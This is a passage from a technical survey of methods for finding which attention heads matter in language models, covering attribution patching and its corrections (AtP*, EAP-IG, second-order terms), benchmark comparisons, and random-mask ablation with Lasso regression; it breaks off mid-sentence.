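A comparison of this size was possible because the prompts are short and the answer is a single token. For example, patching every head in a 70-billion-parameter model, one at a time, on 200 prompts of 50 tokens takes about 7 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 20 hours on a processor that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second. Testing every head individually is therefore practical in a model of this size if the task is simple enough.

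The estimated and measured effects had a linear correlation of 0.983, but a rank correlation of only 0.60. A few heads with large effects dominate the linear correlation. The rank correlation gives equal weight to thousands of heads with effects near zero, where tiny errors can change the order. For choosing a shortlist, the overlap at the top is more useful:

| Length of the list | Share of heads in both the estimated and measured lists |
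|---|---|
| 20 | 95% |
| 50 | 90% |
| 150 | 91% |

In this model, a researcher could have found 19 of the 20 most important heads without patching any of them. Patching the top 150 directly to rank them would take about 3% of the compute of the full comparison.

Pinier and colleagues then relied on attribution patching in 16 more models, but caution that one comparison does not establish its accuracy there. They tested the top of each ranking by zeroing heads in order, starting with the highest. In all 17 models, this did more damage than zeroing heads at random. With 12.5% of the heads zeroed, accuracy was on average 43 points lower than with the same number of random heads zeroed. This is good evidence that the top of the ranking contains important heads, although the random heads came from the whole model and may have been in less important layers.

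When they zeroed 800 random heads in Llama-3.1-70B, about 16%, median accuracy fell from 71.5% to below 50%. Large models do not generally tolerate losing most of their heads, so OPT-66B probably tolerated losing 70% largely because the heads were selected by gradient score. However, the models and tasks differ, and performance on abstract patterns may be easier to disrupt than performance on multiple-choice questions.

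Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, report less favourable results for models of up to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest measured effects in each test, they calculated the gradient estimate's average error as a share of the range of measured effects. In Llama-3.1-8B, the error was about 20% for sentences like the one about Mary and John. For recalling facts, it was 53% in Llama-3.1-8B and 61% in Gemma-2-9B.

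Estimates with these errors can still correlate highly with the true effects. If every estimate were half the true effect, the correlation would be perfect and the order correct, but every size would be wrong. In GPT-2 small, the estimate found 19 of the 20 heads with the largest effects on the Mary and John sentences. The one it missed, a head that detects repeated words, ranked 7th by measured effect but 27th by estimated effect, because the gradient estimate was 4.4 times too small. Zhang and Wang trace such errors to how later layers respond to the patch, and use a further gradient calculation to reduce them.

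Gradient estimates can help identify what matters even when they predict the sizes of effects poorly. In a small four-layer model, Syed and colleagues found that the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the measured effects of connections between components. Across three tasks, though, ranking connections by these estimates was better overall than an established method based on real patching at recovering circuits that people had found by hand.

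The two methods may agree in one model but not in another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares the effects each method gives across the layers of two models that control robots. The correlation was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but 0.089 in π0.5, which is too low to distinguish from chance. A researcher who uses gradients on a new model therefore needs to patch a sample of its heads first, including some with low estimates, because a shortlist would leave those out.

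## Errors in gradient estimates and their corrections

A gradient measures how the answer responds to a very small change in a head, but ablation and patching make a large one. In *AtP\**, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) looked for components that have a large effect when patched but a small one according to the gradient. They found two common causes of these underestimates, saturation and cancellation. Underestimates are more serious than overestimates because a researcher who patches only the top-ranked heads will soon discover any that do little, but will never test an important head that was ranked too low.

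### Saturation

When one position receives nearly all of a head's attention, small changes in its score hardly affect its weight. If only that position's score changes, its weight follows a sigmoid curve, a = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is its score relative to the combined score of the other positions.

Suppose s is 6 on the clean prompt and patching reduces it to 0. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.5, a drop of 0.498. But the slope of the curve at 6 is about 0.0025, so the gradient predicts a drop of 0.015, which is 34 times too small. Taking the gradient on the contrasting prompt overestimates the change instead. The slope at 0 is 0.25, so the predicted drop is 1.5, which is impossible for a weight between 0 and 1.

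This problem arises when the researcher patches a head's query or key, because these determine its attention scores. A head's output is computed after its own softmax and added directly to the residual stream, so errors in the estimate for patching the output come from later parts of the model. Later heads compute queries and keys from the changed stream and pass the resulting scores through their own softmaxes. The MLPs and rescaling steps are also nonlinear, as is the final softmax if M is the log-probability of the answer.

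Zhang and Wang found that this later response matters much more than what happens at the patched component. For MLP neurons, they compared the curvature of the neuron's own activation function with the curvature of the whole network's output with respect to the neuron. The network's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimates with the neuron's own curvature produced errors of more than 750%, larger than the errors without correction.

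### Cancellation

A head can affect the answer both directly and through later layers. When these effects nearly cancel, a small error in estimating one of them can make the estimated total badly wrong. Suppose patching a head lowers the answer's logit by 1.0 directly, and a later layer responds by raising it by 0.9, for a total effect of −0.1. If the gradient estimate is correct for the direct effect but 10% too large for the later layer's response (0.99 instead of 0.9), the estimated total is −0.01, and the head looks ten times less important than it is.

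In self-repair, later layers largely make up for the loss of a head. Gradient estimates are especially unreliable for such heads because the head's direct effect and the later layers' compensation can cancel. Averaging absolute values over texts, as Michel and colleagues did, does not help, because the two effects cancel within a single text.

Kramár and colleagues checked this explanation on three neurons in Pythia-12B that the plain estimate had ranked far too low. Two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, which fits cancellation by later layers. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes.

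### AtP\*

Kramár and colleagues correct both problems in a method they call AtP\*. For saturation, they calculate the change in the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for what comes after. For a query, this takes four steps:

1. Run the model on the contrasting prompt and store the head's query.
2. Run it on the clean prompt and store the head's keys and attention weights.
3. Combine the stored query with the clean keys to get the new attention weights.
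4. Multiply the change in each weight by the gradient of M with respect to that weight, and add up the products.

**estimate = Σⱼ (a′ⱼ − aⱼ) ∂M/∂aⱼ**

In the example above, step 3 gives the true drop of 0.498 instead of 0.015.

Keys take more work because each one affects the attention from every later position. The compute needed to recalculate all the weights for every patched key would grow with the cube of the prompt's length. Changing one key leaves the ratios between the other positions' weights unchanged, so Kramár and colleagues calculate the patched position's new weight and rescale the rest. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If patching lowers the first score to 0, its weight becomes 0.21, and the other two positions divide the remaining 0.79 in the same ratio, getting 0.58 and 0.21. With this shortcut, correcting all the queries and keys takes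 less compute than two forward passes.

For cancellation, they repeat the backward pass once for each of the model's L layers, each time blocking the gradient through one layer's output. This is equivalent to holding that layer's output at its clean value. The score for a prompt pair is then

**score = 1/(L − 1) × Σ | estimate with layer ℓ blocked |, for ℓ from 1 to L**

The sum has L terms, but blocking the head's own layer always gives zero, so the sum is divided by L − 1. In the cancellation example, suppose the model has 12 layers and only one later layer responds to the patch. Blocking that layer leaves the direct effect of 1.0, and blocking any of the ten unrelated layers leaves 0.01. The score is (1.0 + 10 × 0.01) / 11 = 0.1. It matches the true effect exactly only by coincidence, but the head now ranks much higher.

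The main drawback is the compute needed for the extra backward passes. In a 40-layer model with 1,600 heads, they take about as much compute as 80 forward passes, or half that if the researcher reuses intermediate results. Ablating each head separately would take 1,600 forward passes.

Kramár and colleagues tested the method on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They patched each head's query, key, value and output separately at every token, which would take 11,520 patches for GPT-2 small on a 20-token prompt. Their prompts included a city and its country, a sentence like the one about Mary and John, and a pair of unrelated passages. They patched components in the order of each ranking and measured how much compute it took to find and confirm those with the largest true effects.

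Plain attribution patching already needed less compute than the alternatives tested, such as patching in random order or in groups, and AtP\* improved on it. AtP\* worked only slightly less well on the unrelated passages. For attention components, most of the improvement came from recomputing the softmax. Blocking layers helped less when results were averaged over many prompts, because a component whose effects cancel on one prompt often doesn't have that problem on another. The paper therefore recommends the full method for a single pair of prompts, and only the softmax correction for attention heads over many pairs.

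The softmax correction changes only the estimates for queries and keys, so it does not help a researcher who patches only head outputs. For ranking whole heads over many prompts, this advice therefore means using the plain estimate. The study compared ranks, not sizes. AtP\* can still miss components, so Kramár and colleagues add a statistical check on those it ranks low.

Zhang and Wang later reported that AtP\* reduced the error for attention heads in Pythia-410M from 4.4% to 2.9%, compared with 1.0% for their own method. However, they used their own version of AtP\*, which they describe as suppressing gradients from components whose activation region changes, instead of blocking each layer in turn. They also list it as needing the same amount of computation as the plain estimate. The comparison may therefore not apply to the original method.

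### Averaging gradients between the two prompts

Another way to deal with saturation is to take the gradient at several points between the two prompts. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) does this by combining attribution patching with integrated gradients, an older technique for finding which parts of an input matter. The result, EAP-IG, was designed for edges, the connections between one component's output and another's input. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives a version for whole components such as heads:

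**estimate = (a′ − a) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂M/∂a at the input z′ + (k/m)(z − z′), for k from 0 to m − 1**

Here z and z′ are the token vectors of the clean and contrasting prompts. The inputs between them are blends that don't correspond to any real text. If the attention score in the saturation example changes linearly between 0 and 6, the estimated drop is 0.65 with five steps and 0.51 with 50 steps, close to the true 0.498.

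This also makes KL divergence usable, because its gradient is not zero at the blended inputs. One advantage, according to *Beyond Patching* (2026), is that the ranking then targets the same quantity researchers often use to judge the final circuit. The method still needs a contrasting prompt whose tokens line up with those of the clean one.

With m steps, EAP-IG takes m forward and m backward passes, however many heads the model has. Five steps take about as much compute as 15 forward passes. But blending the inputs changes every head at once, so the method does not estimate the effect of patching one head alone.

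Suppose heads A and B each output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the contrasting one, and the answer needs both, so M = A × B. Patching either head alone lowers M from 1 to 0, an effect of −1. Along the path between the prompts, the gradient for A equals the current value of B, which averages 0.5. Each head therefore gets an estimate of −0.5.

Now suppose either head alone is enough, so M = 1 − (1 − A)(1 − B). Patching one head has no effect, and the gradient on the clean prompt is zero. Averaging along the path again gives each head −0.5. In this simple case, EAP-IG divides the joint effect between the heads, as Shapley values do, and finds a pair of backups that a single-head sweep would miss. Real heads may not change in step like this, so EAP-IG is not guaranteed to find backups.

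A researcher can also blend the outputs of one head at a time while holding the others fixed. With enough steps, this should exactly reproduce the effect of patching that head. Zhang and Wang estimate that ten steps for each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B would take about 25 days on one processor for a single task. This is about 30 times as much compute as patching every head directly, so the method is useful only as a check on other estimates.

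### A second-order correction

Zhang and Wang's own method keeps the gradient on the original prompt and adds a term for curvature:

**estimate = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ**

Here δ is the change in the head's output, g is the gradient, and H is the matrix of second derivatives. H is too large to compute in full, but a second backward pass through g · δ gives the product Hδ. For large changes, the method divides δ into several equal steps and recalculates the gradient and curvature at each one.

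For the saturated attention weight, the plain gradient predicts a drop of 0.015, and a single curvature correction raises this only to 0.059. Five steps give 0.488, close to the true drop of 0.498.

Zhang and Wang tested 14 combinations of model and task. The table gives the average error for the top five components, again as a percentage of the range of measured effects. "Names" are sentences like the one about Mary and John, and "years" are sentences about a war that began in a given year, such as 1732, where the model has to give a later end year. The last column comes from integrating along each head's path separately.

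| Model and task | Plain estimate | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated per head, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, years | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run |
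| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | not run |

The correction removed most of the error for names and years in Llama-3.1-8B but very little for facts. In Pythia-410M, a single step overshot and more than doubled the error.

The last column suggests that curvature explains only part of the error. Integrating along each head's path should remove almost all the error, yet it left 40.6% for facts in Gemma-2-2B. Using 35 steps instead of ten did not help in Pythia-410M either, where the error was 18.5%. Much of the remaining error seems to come from something that none of these corrections addresses.

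The median error of the estimates across attention heads fell from 5.1% to 1.3% in GPT-2 small and from 7.4% to 0.8% in Gemma-2-2B. But most heads have small effects, and a shortlist depends on the few with large effects.

The correction improves some shortlists. In GPT-2 small, it moved the repeated-word head that the plain estimate had missed up to 12th place, so the top 20 contained all the right heads. On the years task in the same model, the five-step version found 83% of the top five heads, up from 70%. The correction hardly changed the order of the full list of heads on any task.

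### Whether the correction can cover every head

Zhang and Wang calculate the corrections for all heads together in two backward passes per prompt. In Pythia-410M, this took 2.2 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.8 seconds for the plain estimate. Elsewhere they measure compute in backward passes per head, which wrongly suggests that correcting all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B would take 1,024 separate calculations.

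The two versions calculate different quantities. When every head changes at once, Hδ contains the interactions between heads as well as each head's own curvature. With M = A × B, head A has no curvature of its own, and its plain estimate of −1 is exactly right. The joint calculation adds +0.5 from the interaction with B, which makes the estimate −0.5. Interactions may be small for most heads, but they matter most for heads that work together or back each other up.

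Calculating the correction for one head at a time avoids this, but it takes a forward pass and two backward passes per head, while patching the head takes one forward pass and gives the exact result. The second-order correction is therefore useful for ranking all the heads together, where it is approximate but computationally feasible. For a shortlist, patching takes less compute and is more accurate.

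Zhang and Wang's timings do not make clear which version produced which results. Zhang and Wang report that the one-step correction took 2.4 to 28.7 hours of processor time per task in the 8- and 9-billion-parameter models. Each task had at most 200 prompts, so the correction took at least 43 seconds per prompt, which is longer than a few passes over a short prompt should take.

They also propose a reliability score, the size of the curvature term divided by the size of the plain estimate. In Pythia-410M, a cutoff of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the components it flagged had errors that large. Calculating the score already requires the curvature term, so the one-step correction needs no further compute, and correcting only the flagged heads, as they suggest, would not save any. The score is more useful for choosing which heads to patch.

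Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, combine estimates with real patching more directly. They observe that a few components carry most of the error, that the errors on a single prompt tend to lean in one direction, and that each component's error is similar across prompts for the same task. They patch a small set of components and use the results to correct the others:

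**estimate for component i = measured effect if patched, otherwise gᵢ + cᵢ**

Here gᵢ is the plain gradient estimate and cᵢ is a correction learned from earlier measurements. For example, if the gradient estimate for a head was about 0.6 too low on several prompts, the method would add about 0.6 on the next one. Patching 50 heads in Llama-3.1-8B takes about 5% of the compute of a full sweep. The correction relies on new prompts resembling the ones used to learn it.

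### Connections between components

A gradient estimate can also be too large. For the connections that Syed and colleagues tested, the line of best fit between estimated and measured effects had a slope of 0.531 (R² = 0.27). They took this to mean that the estimates were about twice as large as the true effects.

The slope is weak evidence that the estimates are consistently too large. An R² of 0.27 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.52, and when two sets of numbers have the same spread, the slope of the fitted line equals their correlation. Random scatter alone would therefore produce a slope of about 0.531. The connections with unusually large estimates provide better evidence. When Syed and colleagues gradually changed one of these from its clean value to its contrasting one, the effect grew quickly at first and then levelled off, so the gradient at the clean value overestimated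 the full effect.

The better method can also differ between connections and heads. GIM, another correction, changes how gradients pass back through the softmax and is designed to find better sets of connections. On 12 of 13 tasks, Zhang and Wang found it significantly less accurate than the plain estimate for the heads with the largest effects. On facts in Llama-3.1-8B, the plain estimate found 46% of the top five heads and GIM found 24%.

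### Benchmark results

The standard comparison of these methods is the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), which covers four tasks and five models. In the part on locating circuits, each method ranks a model's components or connections. The test keeps the highest-ranked ones, replaces the rest with their values from a contrasting prompt, and measures how much of the model's performance remains at different circuit sizes.

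The benchmark has two scores. CPR is the area under the performance curve, and higher is better. It can exceed 1 because removing harmful connections can make a circuit outperform the whole model. CMD measures how far the circuit's behaviour differs from the model's in either direction, and lower is better. Mueller and colleagues found that attribution methods and methods that learn which components to keep performed best.

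Zhang and Wang used the benchmark in 2026 to compare the plain estimate, EAP-IG and their five-step correction. Each cell gives CPR, then CMD.

| Model and task | Plain estimate | EAP-IG | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 1.19 / 0.035 | 1.83 / 0.032 | 2.24 / 0.025 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, names | 0.27 / 0.041 | 1.64 / 0.019 | 1.76 / 0.018 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice | 0.86 / 0.086 | 1.15 / 0.070 | 1.33 / 0.027 |
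| Gemma-2-2B, names | 1.28 / 0.045 | 3.29 / 0.054 | 2.15 / 0.054 |
| Gemma-2-2B, multiple choice | 1.47 / 0.071 | 1.58 / 0.078 | 1.97 / 0.051 |
| Gemma-2-2B, science questions | 1.43 / 0.037 | 1.60 / 0.043 | 1.94 / 0.017 |

EAP-IG has a higher CPR than the plain estimate in every row, but a worse CMD in all three Gemma rows. It is therefore better at finding connections that help the answer, but not always better at reproducing the model's behaviour. The five-step correction has a better CPR and CMD than either method in five of the six rows. However, this last result comes from correcting each connection separately, which is the version that takes more compute.

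*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) replaced the gradients in the plain estimate and EAP-IG with RelP, which uses different rules for passing importance back through the network. On the benchmark, RelP worked well for connections between large components in Llama 3.1 models. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) extended the benchmark to more kinds of component and learned the attribution scores by training. Its rankings differed from those of the gradient methods mainly for MLPs. This suggests that the choice of method matters less for attention heads, although similar rankings could share the same mistakes.

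### Variation between prompts

A ranking also depends on which prompts the researcher uses. Méloux, Peyrard and Portet measured this in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) by repeating the estimates and comparing the resulting circuits. They used the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.89 for the names task in GPT-2 small, so two circuits of 100 connections would share about 94. It was 0.64 for the years task in Llama-3.2-1B, or about 78 shared connections out of 100.

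The circuits for the years task nevertheless performed almost equally well, with an average error of 0.22 and a standard deviation of about 4% of that average. A circuit's good performance is therefore weak evidence that any particular connection belongs in it.

They also compared gradient estimates with exact ablation of the same connections on individual prompts. The gradient estimates generally had a smaller mean and standard deviation, but varied more relative to their mean. For example, if ablation gives a mean of 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the gradient gives 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.04, the relative variation is 50% for ablation and 80% for the gradient. In that case, a gradient ranking needs about two and a half times as many prompts as an ablation ranking to reach the same relative precision, which is practical because each gradient estimate takes little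 compute.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that two approaches to locating circuits worked particularly well in a competition based on the benchmark: combining several methods, and filtering out components whose contributions were unstable. Filtering could hinder a search for specialised heads, because it would tend to remove components that matter on only one prompt. Kramár and colleagues saw a few such components, including some that responded to a particular name.

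## Ablating random groups of heads and solving for each head's effect

Gradient methods only estimate the effect of an ablation. Researchers can also save compute by actually ablating many heads at once and then working out which ones caused the drop in performance. This method needs no gradient, so it also works for measures such as whether a long written answer ends with the right number.

Suppose a behaviour depends on exactly one of eight heads, numbered 0 to 7, or 000 to 111 in binary. The researcher runs one test for each of the three digit positions, ablating every head that has a 1 in that position.

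| Heads ablated | If only head 5 matters | If heads 3 and 5 back each other up |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 6, 7 (first digit is 1) | behaviour fails: 1 | behaviour survives: 0 |
| 2, 3, 6, 7 (second digit is 1) | behaviour survives: 0 | behaviour survives: 0 |
| 1, 3, 5, 7 (third digit is 1) | behaviour fails: 1 | behaviour fails: 1 |
| **Result** | **101, head 5** | **001, head 1** |

When only head 5 matters, the three results give its number in binary. The same scheme would find a single important head among 1,024 with ten tests.

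If heads 3 and 5 back each other up, only the third test removes both and breaks the behaviour. The results then match the pattern for head 1, which does nothing. If the behaviour needs both heads, all three tests break it and the results match the pattern for head 7, which is also wrong. Ablating the suspected head by itself would reveal either mistake.

In a real model, several heads usually matter to different degrees, and ablating half the heads would leave little behaviour to measure. Researchers therefore ablate smaller random groups and use regression to estimate each head's effect.

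### From random masks to a coefficient for every head

Bair and colleagues developed a version of this for finding the heads behind a particular skill. It has five steps:

1. Choose a task and a sample of about 100 problems.
2. Draw M random masks, each a list of heads to ablate, usually 1% to 5% of the model's N heads.
3. For each mask, set the outputs of the listed heads to zero and record the model's accuracy.
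4. Fit a regression that gives every head a coefficient.
5. Ablate the five heads with the most negative coefficients together and measure the result.

The regression, called Lasso, finds the coefficients x that minimise

**(1/2M) Σᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ Φᵢⱼxⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |xⱼ|**

Here yᵢ is the accuracy with mask i, and Φᵢⱼ is 1 if mask i ablates head j and 0 otherwise. β₀ is the predicted accuracy with every head active, and xⱼ is the predicted change from ablating head j. The first term rewards a good fit, and the second penalises large coefficients and sets most of them to exactly zero.

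The penalty is necessary because there are far fewer masks than heads. Suppose accuracy is 80% in the intact model, 50% without heads A and B, and 50% without heads A and C. Head A might contribute 30 points and the others nothing, or B and C might contribute 30 points each and A nothing. Both explanations fit perfectly, but the coefficients add up to 30 in the first and 60 in the second, so Lasso selects the first.

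That choice is right only if few heads matter, an assumption Bair and colleagues call sparsity. They also assume additivity, meaning that the damage from ablating several heads is roughly the sum of the damage from ablating each one alone. The regression treats any interaction between heads as noise.

Masks can be purely random or balanced so that each head appears in about the same number of them. For mathematics in Llama-3.1-8B, Bair and colleagues used 100 masks that each ablated 2% of the heads, or about 20, so each head appeared in only two masks. If heads were chosen independently for each mask at this rate, about 13% would never be ablated. Balancing prevents this, and they found it more stable.

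Two masks per head still give very little information. There are 4,950 different pairs of masks, so if the 1,024 heads receive their pairs at random, about 190 of them will have the same pair as another head, and no regression can separate their effects.

The hope that so few masks could be enough comes from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a signal from a small number of measurements. If only k of N numbers are nonzero, and each measurement is a suitable weighted sum of them, O(k log(N/k)) measurements are enough to recover them. With k = 5, k log(N/k) is about 27 for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B and 37 for the 8,832 heads of GLM-4.5. Moving from the smaller model to the larger one would therefore take only about 40% more masks, while a single-head sweep would need more than eight times as many evaluations.

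These numbers are only a guide to growth, because the formula leaves out a constant factor and nobody knows k in advance. The theory also assumes additive effects, and accuracy on 100 problems is a noisy measurement. Bair and colleagues cite the result only as informal motivation, and the largest model they tested has 1,920 heads.

### Results in six models

Bair and colleagues tested the method on six models from the Llama and Qwen families. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MBPP (short programming tasks), and how much it drops after ablating the five heads found for each. The general score averages four tests of reading, common sense and knowledge.

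| Model | Maths, intact | Fall in maths | Fall in general score (maths heads) | Code, intact | Fall in code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 32.9 | 22.8 | 1.0 | 32.2 | 6.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.7 | 40.8 | 1.3 | 46.2 | 10.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.5 | 40.6 | 1.0 | 58.4 | 11.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 63.5 | 31.7 | 0.7 | 53.6 | 49.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.6 | 60.5 | 1.0 | 37.6 | 34.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 45.8 | 23.3 | 0.2 | 36.0 | 36.0 |

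Ablating five random heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered maths accuracy by only 6 points on average, so the chosen heads matter. Ablating the heads found with word problems also cut accuracy on a set of bare calculations by 60.2 points, so they matter beyond the dataset used to find them.

In Llama-3.1-8B, most of the drop in maths accuracy comes from ablating two heads, head 21 in layer 16 and head 13 in layer 15. Ablating only these two lowers accuracy by about 35 points. Nikankin and colleagues had already linked both heads to arithmetic in 2024, reporting that one tends to attend to the first number in a calculation and the other to the second. This agreement is good evidence that the method can find heads with a real function.

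Bair and colleagues' data do not establish their further conclusion that larger models concentrate skills in fewer heads. They base it on larger models losing more points of accuracy when five heads are ablated, but larger models often have more points to lose. As a share of the original accuracy, the loss in maths falls from 69% in the smallest Llama model to 62% in the middle one and 52% in the largest. The Qwen models show no steady trend in maths.

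### How much compute the masks save

For Llama-3.1-8B, Bair and colleagues compared the masks with a single-head sweep and with five rounds of greedy search. Each cell gives the drop after ablating the five selected heads. For swearing, this is the percentage drop in the number of profanities the model writes.

| Task | Greedy search (5,120 evaluations) | One sweep (1,024 evaluations) | Balanced masks |
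|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 55.4 | 47.9 | 48.4 (100 evaluations) |
| Code | 20.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 (200 evaluations) |
| Swearing | 87.5 | 59.9 | 85.4 (200 evaluations) |
| Rhyming | 59.3 | 43.4 | 34.5 (100 evaluations) |

Their claim of up to 50 times fewer evaluations comes from comparing 100 masks with the greedy search. The masks need about a tenth as many evaluations as one sweep for maths and rhyming, and about a fifth as many for code and swearing. They did about as well as the sweep on maths and code, better on swearing and worse on rhyming. The swearing result is noisy, since the test has only 12 prompts, and one head accounts for most of the effect.

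The maths comparison also uses a favourable run. Over repeated runs with 100 masks, the average fall was 40.6 points, with a standard deviation of 6.8. With 300 masks, the average fall was 52.4 points, close to the greedy search's result while using about 6% as many evaluations.

These counts seem to leave out the search for good settings. Bair and colleagues recommend trying 100, 200 and 300 masks at each of three ablation rates and keeping the combination that finds the heads whose ablation does the most damage. Running all nine combinations separately takes 1,800 evaluations, more than the sweep the method is meant to replace. Reusing the first 100 and 200 masks from each set of 300 would reduce this to about 900. The method therefore saves more evaluations when a researcher can carry settings over from a similar model or task, or when the model has many more heads.

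The shortlist is also less reliable than the fall in accuracy suggests. Bair and colleagues treated the sweep's ranking as correct and counted how many of its top heads the masks recovered, averaging over three runs.

| Masks | Share of the top 2 found | Share of the top 5 found | Share of the top 10 found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 200 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| 300 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.27 |

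With 100 masks, the top two heads therefore included only one of the correct two on average. Ablating the top five allows for such errors. In one run, for example, the layer-16 head ranked fourth and was still included. Below the top two, the rankings disagree partly because the sweep's own ranking is unreliable there.

So in practice, the method is useful for finding one or two very important heads. The sweep, the greedy search and both kinds of mask agreed on the top head for swearing and on the top head for rhyming. For code, one head appeared in all four lists, but the masks ranked it only third. The rest of the lists mostly differed. A researcher who needs to know which heads rank third to tenth has to test heads individually.

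### Heads that every task needs

Bair and colleagues found that some heads, which they call universal heads, kept appearing regardless of the task. These heads were in the first two layers of all three Llama models and in the first layer of two Qwen models. The table shows the change in percentage points after ablating each one alone in Llama-3.1-8B. Layer numbers start from 0.

| Head | Maths | Code | Swearing and rhyming | General score |
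|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, head 31 | −5.8 | −47.0 | −6.7 | −13.2 |
| Layer 1, head 29 | −81.3 | −63.4 | +0.3 | −37.9 |
| Layer 1, head 31 | −81.2 | −40.9 | −8.0 | −25.8 |

Without head 29 in layer 1, the model often repeated one sentence of its reasoning on word problems. On programming tasks, it kept returning a function that checks for prime numbers, whatever the question. It still wrote almost as many swear words as before. Counting swear words doesn't show whether the rest of the text has become incoherent, so whether such a head looks important depends on the measure used.

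Universal heads interfere with the regression. When a mask ablates either of the two layer-1 heads, maths accuracy falls to almost zero regardless of which other heads are in the mask. Accuracy can't fall any further, so the heads' effects no longer add up and the mask gives almost no information about the other heads. Each head is in two of the 100 masks, so these two heads can make up to four masks nearly uninformative about the rest.

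Bair and colleagues removed universal heads from their lists before measuring the damage to each skill. This is sensible if the aim is to find heads specific to maths, but it partly explains why the general score fell only slightly. A researcher who studies only one task also would not know which heads to filter out.

A head can also look specific to a subject when it actually handles the question format. Bair and colleagues tried the method on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In Llama-3.2-3B, ablating one head in the first layer cut accuracy to about 25% in all three subjects, the level expected from random guessing. The same happened on MMLU, a general knowledge test with the same format, while performance on most other tasks hardly changed. The head probably helps the model answer this kind of multiple-choice question, so a drop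 in WMDP accuracy after ablating it would not show that the hazardous knowledge was gone.

No method greatly reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on WMDP. Ablating the five selected heads lowered accuracy by 0.5 points in biology, 3.2 in chemistry and 2.6 in cybersecurity. Bair and colleagues suggest that heads for specific knowledge may emerge only in larger models. The results are equally consistent with knowledge being spread over many heads or stored in MLPs, which the masks do not ablate.

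### How many heads to ablate at once

The share of heads that each mask ablates affects which effects the regression can detect. In the earlier example with two heads, A and B, performance is either 0 or 1. If either head suffices, ablating A lowers performance only in masks that also ablate B. If the model needs both, ablating A lowers performance only in masks that leave B active. The table gives the average damage from ablating A when each head is chosen for a mask independently.

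| Share of heads ablated | Either head suffices | The model needs both |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Light masks rarely include the same two heads together, so they give nearly the same answer as a single-head sweep and also miss backup heads. With the 100 balanced masks used for maths in Llama-3.1-8B, a given pair has only about a 4% chance of appearing in the same mask even once. Heavy masks reveal backups but understate the effects of heads that depend on each other.

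In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) ablated many heads at once to find which ones bring information from an image into the text. They tested ten models that answer questions about images, asking each to name the main object in a photograph. Ablating heads one at a time in LLaVA-1.5-7B showed little, because in 80% of cases no head accounted for more than 5% of the difference in the answer's logit between the intact model and one in which no head can draw on the image.

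They then ablated a random 75% of the heads 10,000 times for each image. They put the answer's logit on a scale from 0, with every head ablated, to 1, with every head intact, and fitted

**predicted logit = b + Σⱼ xⱼθⱼ**

where xⱼ is 1 if head j is intact and θⱼ is its contribution. Unlike the masks in the previous formula, here a 1 marks a head that stays on. They fitted the model to 8,000 of the masks and tested it on the other 2,000. Across the ten models, it explained 77% to 92% of the variation in the logit.

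To check the ranking, Kim and colleagues started with every head ablated and restored them in order of θ until the logit passed 0.8. This took fewer heads than restoring them by single-ablation effect, by attention to the image or at random. Ablating the top heads until the logit fell below 0.2 took many more heads than restoring it to 0.8, and the gap grew with model size. A small set of heads is enough to produce the answer, but others can produce it too, as expected if heads are redundant. A head's θ did not correlate significantly with its attention to the image.

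Kim and colleagues could use heavy masks because they removed much less from each head. They replaced only the keys and values at the image positions with averages over 100 other images, so every head could still process the text. Zeroing the full output of 75% of the heads would leave most language models unable to answer anything.

The method used more compute than a sweep. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 1,024 heads, so 10,000 masks take about ten times as many evaluations. One image took 0.81 hours on a single processor, and 200 images took about 160 hours. The extra evaluations measured how heads work in groups, which a sweep cannot do. They also gave the regression more measurements than unknowns, so it did not need to assume sparsity.

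### Modelling interactions between heads

An additive regression gives both members of a pair the same coefficients at 50% ablation whether they are backups or partners. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, add terms for combinations. They write performance f, with the set S of heads active, as

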